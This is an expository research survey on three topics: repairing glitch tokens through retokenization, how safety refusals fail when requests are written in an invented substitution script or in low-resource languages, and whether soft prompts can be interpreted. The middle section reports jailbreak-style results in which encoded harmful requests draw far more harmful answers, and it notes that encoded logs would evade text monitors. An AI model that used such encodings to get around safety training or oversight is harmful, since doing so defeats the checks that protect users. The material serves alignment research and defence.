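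*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) changes how text is split into tokens and leaves the model unchanged. It began with the obvious approach of deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer produces the token's parts instead. On Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 37 percent of the glitch tokens but broke nearly 10 percent of the normal ones. Because there are many more normal tokens, the total number of glitch tokens rose. The same thing happened with Qwen3.8-27B. For example, its tokenizer needs the glitch token "rastructure" as a step in building "Infrastructure", so deleting the rule for the first also broke the second.

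GlitchPatch keeps the merge rules and works in two stages:

1. Before deployment, the program lists alternative splits of each glitch token that use only normal tokens. It ranks the candidates, tests the best ones in complete prompts and saves a replacement only if it passes a further set of tests.
2. When a user sends text, the program tokenizes it as usual and then replaces any glitch token that has a saved alternative. All other tokens stay the same.

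Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. They identified glitch tokens with the repetition, spelling and length tests from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team. GlitchPatch fixed 85.1 percent of the glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.7 percent for the best method that changes the model's internals. The share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test fell from 14.9 to 2.3 percent. No normal tokens got worse, as the design guarantees. Preparing the replacements took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight data-center GPUs.

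These figures use the broad definition of a glitch token, so many of the repaired tokens had probably been in the training data and had only caused spelling or counting errors. But the method did nearly as well, at 82.2 percent, on tokens that failed the repetition test. It also raised average accuracy in five models from 45.2 to 67.8 percent on more realistic tasks, which were questions, copying exercises and code that contained glitch tokens.

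About 5 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no alternative split, mostly because they are already single characters or bytes. Replacement splits are also specific to one version of a model, so a provider has to prepare new ones after further training.

The success of this repair shows how the two problems differ. When a word is split in an unusual way, the model has still learned each of the pieces and can usually identify the word. But it has learned almost nothing about a badly under-trained token, even though it may handle the same string well when it is split into smaller pieces.

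In a safety test, Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of them before the repair and 6.1 percent after it. The text and the weights were the same both times, so the unusual splits made the models safer, whereas in Geh and colleagues' experiments unusual splits made them less safe. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Tang and colleagues chose splits that the model could read accurately and Geh and colleagues chose splits that made it comply, so a split doesn't weaken refusals just by being unusual.

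Glitch tokens appear in the text, and a vocabulary is finite, so a provider can list the known ones and check every input for them. Unusual splits can't be found this way, but a provider that controls the tokenizer can remove them without detecting them.

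## Alignment under an invented way of writing

Researchers can change the letters of a text by a rule the model has never seen, teach the model to read the result, and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* reports this test on eight models. Most of them kept much of their skill in the new form but gave harmful answers far more often, a gap the paper calls the alignment–utility asymmetry.

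The idea behind the test goes back at least to *Jailbroken* (2023), which used the term "mismatched generalization" for cases in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Its examples included Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had probably learned to read in pretraining.

A related debate concerns much more capable systems. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicted that when an AI's capabilities start to work far outside its training, its alignment will not carry over. *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of the debate, also gives the optimistic argument that an AI robustly motivated to be harmless could apply that motivation in a wide range of situations. Pessimists doubt that training produces such a motivation. Prompting a model in an invented script tests a small version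 of this disagreement.

### How the experiment works

Li and colleagues taught the models an invertible rewriting rule. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and gave Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 examples in the prompt. In the main runs, a small share of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

Each model then answered the same questions in plain English and in the new form. This gives two differences:

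change in skill = U_new − U_plain

change in harm = A_new − A_plain

U is the percentage of correct answers on a skill test, and A is the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. If skill and safety carried over equally well, both differences would be close to zero.

The skill tests were MMLU (questions on many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic problems), with 100 questions from each. The harmful requests were 100 prompts from AdvBench. The researchers converted the replies back into English, and two other language models scored each one for harm from 1 to 5. A reply counted as harmful only if both scores were at least 3. A human reviewer agreed with 96 percent of the labels for GPT-4.1 mini's replies in the new form.

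### Skill and harmful answers in the new form

The table shows the results for the fine-tuned models. Each cell gives the percentage in plain English, followed by the percentage in the new form.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, not adapted | 79.3 → 0 | 90.7 → 0 | 85.7 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
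| Llama-3-8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

As Llama-3-8B learned the script, its skill and its harmful answers in that script both rose from near zero, while its harmful answers in plain English stayed rare. The control, in the first row, has zeros for both skill and harm, which shows that this gap appears only once a model can read the script.

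Two models don't fit the general pattern. Qwen lost almost all its arithmetic ability in the new form but still gave harmful answers to 67 percent of the requests. Mistral already gave harmful answers to 80 percent of the requests in plain English, so there was little room for an increase.

The table makes the skills look somewhat better preserved than they were, because fine-tuning had already lowered some of the plain-English scores. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 84.3 percent on ARC-Challenge before adaptation and 57.3 percent afterward. The adapted GPT-4.1 mini, tested in the new form, scored a third lower than the original model on MMLU but almost as high on the other two tests.

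Among the models that learned from examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash lost 7.3 points on MMLU, 2 on GSM8K and none on ARC-Challenge. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3 to 43.0 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0 to 12.0 percent. Claude remained accurate in science and arithmetic but did worse on MMLU, where it often withheld an answer or asked for clarification.

Refusals carried over to some extent. In one run, Claude refused 85 of the 100 rewritten requests, 79 in the new script and six in English. Gemini refused 42 and complied with 50. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only one and usually refused in plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals to these prompts, which Li and colleagues attribute to filtering by the provider. Such a filter prevents the harmful answer but also hides whether the model would have given one.

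With only 100 harmful requests, the rates are imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n requests is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Claude's 12 percent has a standard error of 3.2 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 18 percent. The increases of 50 to 60 points are far too large to be chance. The researchers also repeated the test with 300 requests on three models and found similar gaps, but the extra 200 requests were paraphrases of the original 100, so they add less information than new ones would.

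The effect also appeared in larger models. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2 to 63 percent for Llama-3-70B and from 11 to 67 percent for Gemma-4-31B, while no skill score changed by more than four points. The effect was much smaller in three-turn conversations, where Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 13.3 to 18.7 percent with the same mix of training examples as in the main test.

### Adaptation without harmful examples

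The harmful examples in the main runs could have taught the models to comply, so Li and colleagues repeated the adaptation with only harmless examples. Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to 40.3 percent of requests in the new form, compared with 1.7 percent in plain English. Harmful examples were therefore not necessary for the effect, but adding more of them raised the rate in the new form to as much as 79.7 percent.

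The harmful examples matter more for Gemini. With only harmless examples in the prompt, its rate rose from 1 to 11 percent, so most of the 43 percent in the main test seems to depend on the harmful ones. Claude's rate rose from 0 to 28 percent with only harmless examples, higher than the 12 percent with harmful ones. The harmful examples may have made Claude more suspicious, but the study did not test this.

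Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in ordinary English. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that 100 harmless examples were enough to raise the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent. GPT-4.1 mini's rate in plain English rose less after adaptation, from 0 to 13.3 percent, so its 74.3 percent rate in the new form can't all be due to the script.

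Li and colleagues added the same refusals to Llama-3-8B's harmless training data, either in plain English or in the new form. Comparing the results helps separate the two effects.

| Refusal examples added | Harmful answers, plain English | Harmful answers, new form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| In plain English | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| In the new form | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Training the model to refuse in English made almost no difference, while training it to refuse in the new form removed most of the harmful answers without reducing skill. If fine-tuning had only worn down the model's refusals, the English training should have helped. This is the clearest evidence in the study that refusals learned in one form don't automatically carry over to another. The runs with examples in the prompt also support this, since they involved no fine-tuning that could damage refusals.

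The result also suggests a remedy, but only for a script the developer knows about. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to rearrange the English alphabet into a substitution cipher, and the study did not test whether refusals learned in one script carry over to another.

### Why skill might carry over better

The comparison between skill and safety is not entirely even. The harmless examples included the same kinds of questions as the skill tests, so the models had practiced answering them in the new script, but they had not practiced refusing. Every harmless example also shows the model giving an answer, which could teach it to answer anything written in that script and so override refusals that might otherwise have carried over.

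A cleaner test would use a model that could read the script without any adaptation. The Base64 results in *Jailbroken* come close to this, because the models had learned the encoding in pretraining. They still followed harmful instructions written in it, so the habit of answering is probably not the whole explanation. Geh and colleagues' explanation for unusual token splits is that refusals are tied to the usual form of a request, which would fit both results.

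Safe behavior may also be inherently harder to generalize than unsafe behavior. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate an unsafe one, in simulated drone flight and in office tasks for AI agents. The models learned both kinds of behavior about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behavior carried over to new tasks much less well.

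### Controls for the type of task and answer

A fall in multiple-choice accuracy is hard to compare with a rise in the rate of harmful answers, because the two measure different things. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request. For instance, they replaced a request for an article on trafficking endangered species with one for an article on protecting them. GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled 99.0 percent of the harmless requests in plain English and 98.3 percent in the new form. The rate fell by between 1.6 and 4.4 points for the other three models in this test. These losses were small, so the models could still follow open-ended instructions in the new form, which the skill tests alone could not establish.

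The main experiments also required fine-tuned models to restate each skill question in English before answering, but not each harmful request. To remove this difference, the researchers took models adapted on harmless examples and tested them both with restatement required for all inputs and with it required for none.

| Required format | Llama-3-8B, harmful answers | Gemma-7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
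| Restate only the skill questions | 40.3% | 49.3% |
| Restate nothing | 41.3% | 48.7% |
| Restate everything | 14.3% | 20.7% |

The gap remained when the models did not restate the request, so the difference in format did not cause it. But when they first wrote out the harmful request in English, they gave far fewer harmful answers. The models could evidently still refuse, and having the request in English was often enough to make them do so.

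Restating the request would also help a monitor that reads text. In the main setup, both the harmful request and the reply are in the invented script, so a person reading the log would notice something odd but couldn't tell what it was. An automated guard model would also have to understand the script.

### Other rules and damaged text

The effect occurs with more than one rule. Two other kinds of substitution raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers, one from 4.7 to 73.3 percent and the other from 11.0 to 66.7 percent. A type of rewriting without substitution raised Gemini's rate from 1.0 to 23.3 percent.

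Other kinds of aligned behavior also suffered. GPT-4.1 mini sided with a user's stated opinion over the reference answer in 70.3 percent of cases in the new form, compared with 56.0 percent in plain English. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, it chose the stereotyped option 28.7 percent of the time in the new form and 7.3 percent in plain English. Gemini showed similar increases. This evidence is weaker than the refusal results, because a model that misreads part of a question may fall back on the user's opinion or a stereotype.

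Li and colleagues randomly deleted characters in the rewritten text or replaced them with wrong ones to find out where the effect disappears. With these errors, Llama-3-8B did worse on the skill tests and gave fewer harmful answers. At the highest error rate, 40 percent, it scored below 3 percent on every skill test and gave harmful answers to 0.7 percent of requests. We would expect this if the model has to understand a request before it can comply.

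By contrast, when extra characters were inserted at an error rate of 30 percent, the skill scores were all 1 percent or lower, but the model still gave harmful answers to 45 percent of requests. A manual review found a similar rate, with 37 percent of replies to harmful requests following the instruction coherently and another 7 percent partly relevant. The rest were irrelevant or gibberish. For the harmless counterparts, the corresponding figures were 28 and 12 percent.

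Inserted characters leave all the original symbols in place and in order, so the model could probably understand the general request but not the details needed for an exact answer. A score near zero on a skill test therefore doesn't prove that a model can't understand requests in that form. Some of the zeros are also due to strict marking, since a fine-tuned model's answer counted as wrong unless the model had first restated the question. Without this rule, guessing alone would earn about 25 percent on MMLU.

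### What happens inside the model

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama-3-8B, first by switching off the changes fine-tuning had made to different groups of its 32 layers. Without the changes to the first eight layers, the model restated 2.3 percent of questions correctly, down from 85.3 percent, and its skill in the new form fell to zero, while its skill in plain English was unaffected. These early layers are therefore essential for decoding the script, but they aren't sufficient. Keeping only their changes gave a skill score of 17.3 percent in the new form, compared with 57.0 percent for the full model.

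The researchers then trained probes on plain English requests to distinguish harmful ones from their harmless counterparts, and applied the same probes to the rewritten versions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one (50 percent for guessing).

| Text | Layers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 16–20 | about 99% |
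| New form | 0–7 | about 50% |
| New form | 16–20 | about 80% |

The researchers conclude that the model still represents harmfulness in the invented writing, but less distinctly and in later layers than in plain English. They have fairly good evidence that the representation is less distinct, but incomplete evidence that it appears later, because they give no figure for plain English in the early layers, where the probe might also do poorly.

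The lower accuracy could also be a fault of the probe. The information may be clearly present in the new form, but arranged so that a probe trained only on English can't detect it. The model's own refusal mechanism could fail to detect it for the same reason. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that harmfulness probes with more than 98 percent accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Training probes on more varied text may help, since *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports over 99 percent accuracy on unfamiliar encodings for probes trained on several others.

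The researchers used activation patching to test whether the weaker signal causes the harmful answers, because a probe can't show this. Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations during one run with those from another. While the model processed a rewritten harmful request, they inserted activations from the same request in plain English. The rate of harmful answers fell from 52 to 2 percent in the model adapted on harmless examples, and from 68 to 8 percent in the model from the main test.

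This shows that the adapted model can still refuse if its earlier layers supply the right activations. It is less clear which part of those activations matters, because they contain the whole plain-English request as well as a signal that it is harmful. Patching may therefore just let the model read the request in English. Li and colleagues also report no control with activations from a harmless request, which would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting the reply.

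Guo and colleagues found a somewhat different failure in models fine-tuned on ordinary English. The refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but a signal to comply outweighed it near the output. In both studies, fine-tuning left the ability to refuse largely intact but stopped it from controlling the answer.

### Comparison with rare natural languages

Nobody writes in an invented script by accident, so these results reveal little about everyday use. But models also refuse harmful requests less often in some languages that people speak. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9 percent of them in English, 3.5 percent in German, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal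 across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9 percent of harmful prompts in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik.

A single direction in the activations largely controls refusal, and Wang and colleagues found that removing the English direction also made models comply in other languages. They attribute the weaker refusals outside English to models separating harmful and harmless prompts less clearly. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their measure Llama separated the two better in Yoruba than in German. Ivanova found that adding the English direction reduced Qwen's compliance from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian but only from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik.

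These rates aren't directly comparable with those for the invented script. Ivanova counted every non-refusal as compliance, including any confused or useless answers, and neither study tested ordinary skills in the same languages. An invented script gives researchers more control, because they know the model hasn't seen it before and can measure skill and safety as the model learns it. Models don't seem to have much trouble learning such a form. In *ConlangBench* (2026), they learned to translate all eight constructed languages tested, including Esperanto and Toki Pona, from parallel texts.

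## Soft prompts and what their nearest words say

Unlike an invented script, which is new to a model but still consists of tokens, a soft prompt consists of learned vectors that usually match no token, so a log of the conversation has no text to record for them. Each vector can be replaced with the token whose embedding is closest, but experiments since 2021 show that the resulting words can have almost nothing to do with what the vectors make the model do. Models can sometimes describe the vectors in words, but how well depends heavily on the training method.

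### Training vectors while the model stays fixed

The method that Lester and colleagues introduced starts with examples of a task, such as movie reviews labeled positive or negative. A program places a few vectors, P, in front of the embedded text of each example and adjusts them to minimize

L(P) = −Σ log p(y_i | P, x, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

where x is the input and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. GCG minimizes the same kind of loss by swapping tokens, but a vector can move by any small amount, so ordinary gradient descent works:

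P ← P − η ∂L/∂P

Here η is the step size. The program changes only P, although the gradient passes back through every layer of the model. Melamed and colleagues also used this method to make evil twins out of vectors instead of tokens.

Lester and colleagues tried starting the vectors from random numbers, from the embeddings of common tokens, and from the embeddings of the task's answer labels. Labels worked best on smaller models, but the choice made no difference on the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. On that model, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, while adjusting less than one twenty-thousandth as many parameters.

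Researchers can also train a soft prompt to imitate a teacher, such as a further-trained copy of the model or the same model with a written instruction. They then often report how much of the difference between the two the soft prompt removes:

gap closed = 1 − KL(teacher ‖ model with soft prompt) / KL(teacher ‖ model alone)

This is 0 if the soft prompt has no effect and 1 if it makes the model's predictions identical to the teacher's.

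### Nearest-token projection

Nearest-token projection converts a soft prompt into tokens by comparing each of its vectors with every embedding in the vocabulary and picking the token with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some studies use the dot product or Euclidean distance instead.

In their first results with this method, Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens nearest to a prompt vector were often variants or synonyms of one another, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". The tokens nearest to random vectors were not related in this way. "Science", "technology" and "engineering" came up often in prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concern nature or science. The task's answer labels also appeared among the nearest tokens, even when the vectors had started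 from random values. But the nearest words did not form readable instructions.

### Making a soft prompt project to a chosen text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading these readings can be. They trained soft prompts to do one task while projecting to a text about something else, by adding a second term to the loss:

L′(P) = L(P) + γ · (1/k) Σ ‖p_i − e(t_i)‖²

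The chosen text has k tokens, e(t_i) is the embedding of the i-th token, and p_i is the i-th vector of the soft prompt. The second term grows as the vectors move away from the text, and γ sets its weight. If γ is zero, this is ordinary soft-prompt training. If γ is very large, the vectors become the text's embeddings and the model does the task badly. Setting γ to 0.01 gave a reasonable balance on every task.

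The main experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification datasets. Of the 62 chosen texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from The Pile, a large text collection. For each text and dataset pair, the researchers trained prompts with and without the extra term. Both kinds had the same length and started from the embeddings of the chosen text.

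| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without → with the extra term | Relative loss | Word overlap with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Movie reviews, two ratings | 92.4% → 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Movie reviews, five ratings | 50.3% → 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | News topics | 88.1% → 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective | 90.5% → 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% → 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

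The average overlap is about 94 percent, which usually means one wrong word, and the average loss of accuracy is below 2 percent. With one prompt, the model sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, although the prompt's nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, it rated movie reviews about as well as usual, although the nearest tokens formed a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. Khashabi and colleagues call this disconnect "prompt waywardness".

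A correct description didn't help either. The researchers wrote a true definition of each task and trained prompts to project to it. These prompts lost 1.6 percent of their accuracy on average, about as much as prompts that projected to irrelevant text did.

Some of the imperfect matches do contain a word related to the task. In two published examples from SST-5, the mismatched word was "terrible", one of the five ratings. Both prompts scored slightly higher than the ones that matched the text exactly. This fits Lester and colleagues' finding that answer labels tend to appear in the projection when nothing prevents it.

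Longer prompts worked better. With only four vectors, the researchers found it hard to keep accuracy high, and the overlap fell below 60 percent. With 14 or more, the overlap was nearly complete and little accuracy was lost. The loss of accuracy was also smaller in larger models. On SST-2, it fell from 1.2 percent for the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) to 0.2 percent for the largest (1.5 billion). Even the largest is tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the same way.

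### Why many soft prompts share one text

Khashabi and colleagues' explanation is partly geometric. Suppose the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token's embedding is D. Any vector within D/2 of the first embedding is closer to it than to any other, so it projects to that token. There are infinitely many such vectors, and the full region that projects to the token is usually larger. Each embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so a prompt of 14 vectors has 17,920 numbers that can vary within these regions without changing the projected text.

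This shows that a text can't identify a unique soft prompt, but it doesn't explain why such a small region contains a prompt that sorts news articles. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that the model's depth is responsible. The vectors enter before the first layer, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into very different outputs. The results for larger models are consistent with this, but larger GPT-2 models are wider as well as deeper, so the results don't isolate the effect of depth.

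### What ordinary training does to the nearest words

Khashabi and colleagues steered the projection, so their experiment shows what is possible, not what usually happens. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined soft prompts without such steering in six models. Each prompt had 256 vectors, trained to reproduce skills that another copy of the model had gained from reinforcement learning.

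In every model, 84 to 100 percent of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token. Yet in five of the six models the vectors had moved far from it, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34 (an angle of 70 to 76 degrees). In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions tend to be almost perpendicular, so a vector can turn this far and still be closer to its starting token than to any other. The projected text therefore mostly reflects the tokens that the researchers happened to start with.

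The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose vectors turned by less than 3 degrees. Zhang and colleagues found that one math prompt for this model closed 86.8 percent of the gap to the teacher, compared with 2 percent for its starting vectors, so a small change in direction can produce a large change in behavior.

This prompt mainly made the model check its work. It raised the probability of words such as "But" and "Check" and lowered that of "So" and "Thus". However, a written instruction to question every intermediate result closed only 2.1 percent of the gap, and a longer version closed 1.6 percent. This may be partly because the soft prompt acts mainly through the reply. When the researchers let only the reply's tokens attend to it, 80 percent of its benefit remained, compared with 33 percent when only the input's tokens could.

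Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put in words. That goes further than their evidence, because they tried only three written instructions, and an automated search might have found a better one. The weaker claim that soft prompts and written instructions work differently has more support. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) also found different internal mechanisms for the two.

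### Putting the projected words back into the model

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest words loses all of the prompt's performance gain, which suggests that those words don't capture what the soft prompt does. They propose two reasons. Embeddings are sparsely scattered, so a soft vector is usually far from the nearest one, and replacing it discards a lot of information. The model has also never been trained on the space between embeddings, where its behavior may change abruptly.

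They state this result without separate figures, and their own soft prompts are a weak test of it. T5-small, a Google model, scored 62 percent on BoolQ with a soft prompt and 38 percent without one. But about 62 percent of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would score about the same. Zhang and colleagues' results support it better. Their GPT-OSS vectors project almost entirely to the starting tokens, and those tokens closed only 2 percent of the gap.

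Patel and colleagues also tried to make prompts readable by penalizing high perplexity. They used reinforcement learning to find prompts of real tokens that made a small model classify movie reviews. With a light penalty, accuracy fell from 81 to 71 percent, and a typical prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The second is no clearer, so low perplexity is a poor measure of whether a prompt makes sense. The loss of accuracy may be specific to this search, since the sampling method in *BayesPrompt* found much more readable prompts with little loss.

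According to Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing the two directly may be misleading. This is compatible with Khashabi and colleagues' finding that effective prompts exist very close to any text, because nothing in ordinary training keeps prompts there. But distance can't be the only reason that soft prompts are hard to read, because the GPT-OSS prompt and the deliberately misleading ones stayed close to real tokens and their projections were still uninformative.

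### Asking the model to describe a soft prompt

Projection treats each vector separately and ignores what the model does with it. Alternatively, the model can process the vectors and then describe them. The simplest way to do this is to ask the model directly, but that can fail in the same way as projection. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for a model that finds objects in images. When asked what the vectors meant, the model described the nearest token, which was usually the space character they had started from.

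The researchers then had the model describe objects while the soft prompt was active, and turned its descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The same procedure scored 12.2 without the soft prompt, so the soft prompt contributed very little to the result.

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, developed a less direct method called InSPEcT. It has three steps:

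1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at one layer.
2. Prepare a second input that lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with placeholder tokens.
3. Insert the saved activations at the placeholders, at a chosen layer, and let the model continue the list.

If the model represents the soft prompt as a task, it should continue with a description of that task. For a news-sorting prompt on Llama 2, one description was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world", which names all four categories. The descriptions were generally more accurate for longer prompts and for prompts that worked well on their task.

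InSPEcT could also reveal shortcuts that a plain task description would omit. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers. They asked for the features used in the task instead of a task description. As training progressed, the associated words appeared more often in the output. When these words appeared, the model's predictions tended toward the associated answer. When they were absent, the predictions showed no such tendency on average. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the descriptions contain information about the model's behavior.

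The main difficulty with InSPEcT is choosing the two layers. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 possible pairs, and Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that most produce nonsense. Finding a good pair requires correct descriptions to compare the outputs with, which nobody has for an unknown soft prompt. When the researchers picked a pair using known prompts and applied it to new classification prompts, InSPEcT named none of the right labels.

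Kongsomjit and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate soft prompts into text. They trained one version on soft prompts for thousands of small classification tasks, and it named 80 percent of the labels for new tasks. They trained another version on a more varied set of 539 tasks. To test that version's descriptions, they used them as ordinary prompts and measured how closely the model's output matched the correct output. The descriptions scored 0.22, or 32 percent of the soft prompts' score of 0.7. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13 percent of the soft prompts' score.

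The 32 percent figure may understate the quality of the translations. The original human instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so much of the shortfall is probably due to how little a short instruction can achieve on this model. However, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten translations of each prompt and kept the one that worked best on training examples, which raises the score somewhat.

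A more serious problem is that a wrong translation can be just as fluent as a right one. For the five movie ratings, the translator described a task that sorts messages into invitations, requests to retweet and other information. The researchers also acknowledge that the translator learned from descriptions of what each task is, not of how a soft prompt does it. If a soft prompt did its task but had a hidden bias, the translation would therefore probably leave out the bias.

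### Training a soft prompt inside a sentence

The methods so far take a finished soft prompt and try to interpret it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), published on a personal research page in April, instead changes how the soft prompt is trained. The experiments used soft prompts of four vectors and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The teacher was the same model given a written instruction, so the correct description was known in advance.

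For the instruction "Be concise", an ordinary soft prompt in front of the user's message closed 97 percent of the gap. Its nearest tokens included "London" and a Korean word for "became", all with cosine similarities of around 0.09. The model's own descriptions of the soft prompt were not much more helpful. One mentioned summarizing the instruction "in a concise way", but another was "Rewrite", and in another the model guessed that the instruction meant "Continue the text". For a soft prompt that made the model answer in Spanish, every description was in Spanish, because the vectors affected the descriptions in the same way as any other reply.

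In the alternative method, the vectors filled the blank in a sentence frame such as "Be ___", "Please ___" or "You should ___" during training. The frame changed from step to step, so the vectors could not depend on any one wording. The resulting prompt for conciseness closed 99 percent of the gap. The model described this prompt as "Be concise" and the Spanish prompt, in English, as "Please respond in Spanish".

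*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses a similar approach, training the embedding of a new word on examples of its use while the model stays frozen. The April study suggests that placing the new word in ordinary sentences may be what lets a model define it.

### Measuring distance from natural text

The study also tested whether the two kinds of soft prompt differ inside the model, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of components, called features. It converts an activation x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and uses the list to compute a reconstruction x̂. Researchers can often link a feature to a concept by looking at the texts that activate it. The reconstruction error is the size of the difference,

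error = ‖x − x̂‖²

or a scaled version of it. Because the autoencoder learns from activations on natural text, a large error suggests that an activation is unlike those that text normally produces.

At layer 17, in the middle of the network, the error for the ordinary soft prompt for conciseness was roughly 50 times that of random tokens. The error for the prompt trained in a frame was close to the random-token level. Random tokens are not natural text either, so the ordinary prompt may be even further from real writing than the comparison with random tokens shows, and the framed prompt is not necessarily close to real writing.

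The researcher also counted how many of the teacher's active features at this layer were active for each soft prompt. The study's third target was a dramatic literary style, which the researcher had produced by changing the teacher's activations directly instead of writing an instruction.

| Target | Features active in the teacher | Shared by ordinary soft prompt | Shared by framed soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
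| Be concise | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Respond in Spanish | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Literary style | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The framed prompts shared more features with the written instructions in every case, including features for brevity and for Spanish. But the overlap was only 7 percent for conciseness and 13 percent for Spanish, so the model processes the framed prompts differently from the written instructions.

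The literary style also shows that a frame can make a prompt less effective. The framed prompt closed 66 percent of the gap, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary one. The model described it with phrases such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard", but also with names that it seems to have invented. It is hard to judge how accurate these descriptions are because there is no written instruction to compare them with.

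### Off-manifold as a matter of degree

Both soft prompts for conciseness consist of vectors that match no token, and they have nearly the same effect on the model's replies, but their reconstruction errors differ enormously. This suggests that inputs can be off the natural-text manifold to different degrees, and that an input can lie outside the vocabulary without producing very unusual activations. The distance from the manifold also depends on the target and the layer. The ordinary soft prompt for Spanish was much closer to the random-token level than the ordinary one for conciseness, and for both targets the ordinary and framed versions differed most at layer 17.

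The link between this distance and the quality of the descriptions is less certain. If unusual activations were the whole problem, the model should have described the ordinary Spanish prompt fairly well, but it did not. The frame may help mainly because it trains the vectors to act as a word in a sentence, which is also their role when someone asks the model what they mean. Training a soft prompt without a frame but with a penalty on reconstruction error would help separate the two explanations. Reconstruction error can also be large for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as an activation of unusual length.

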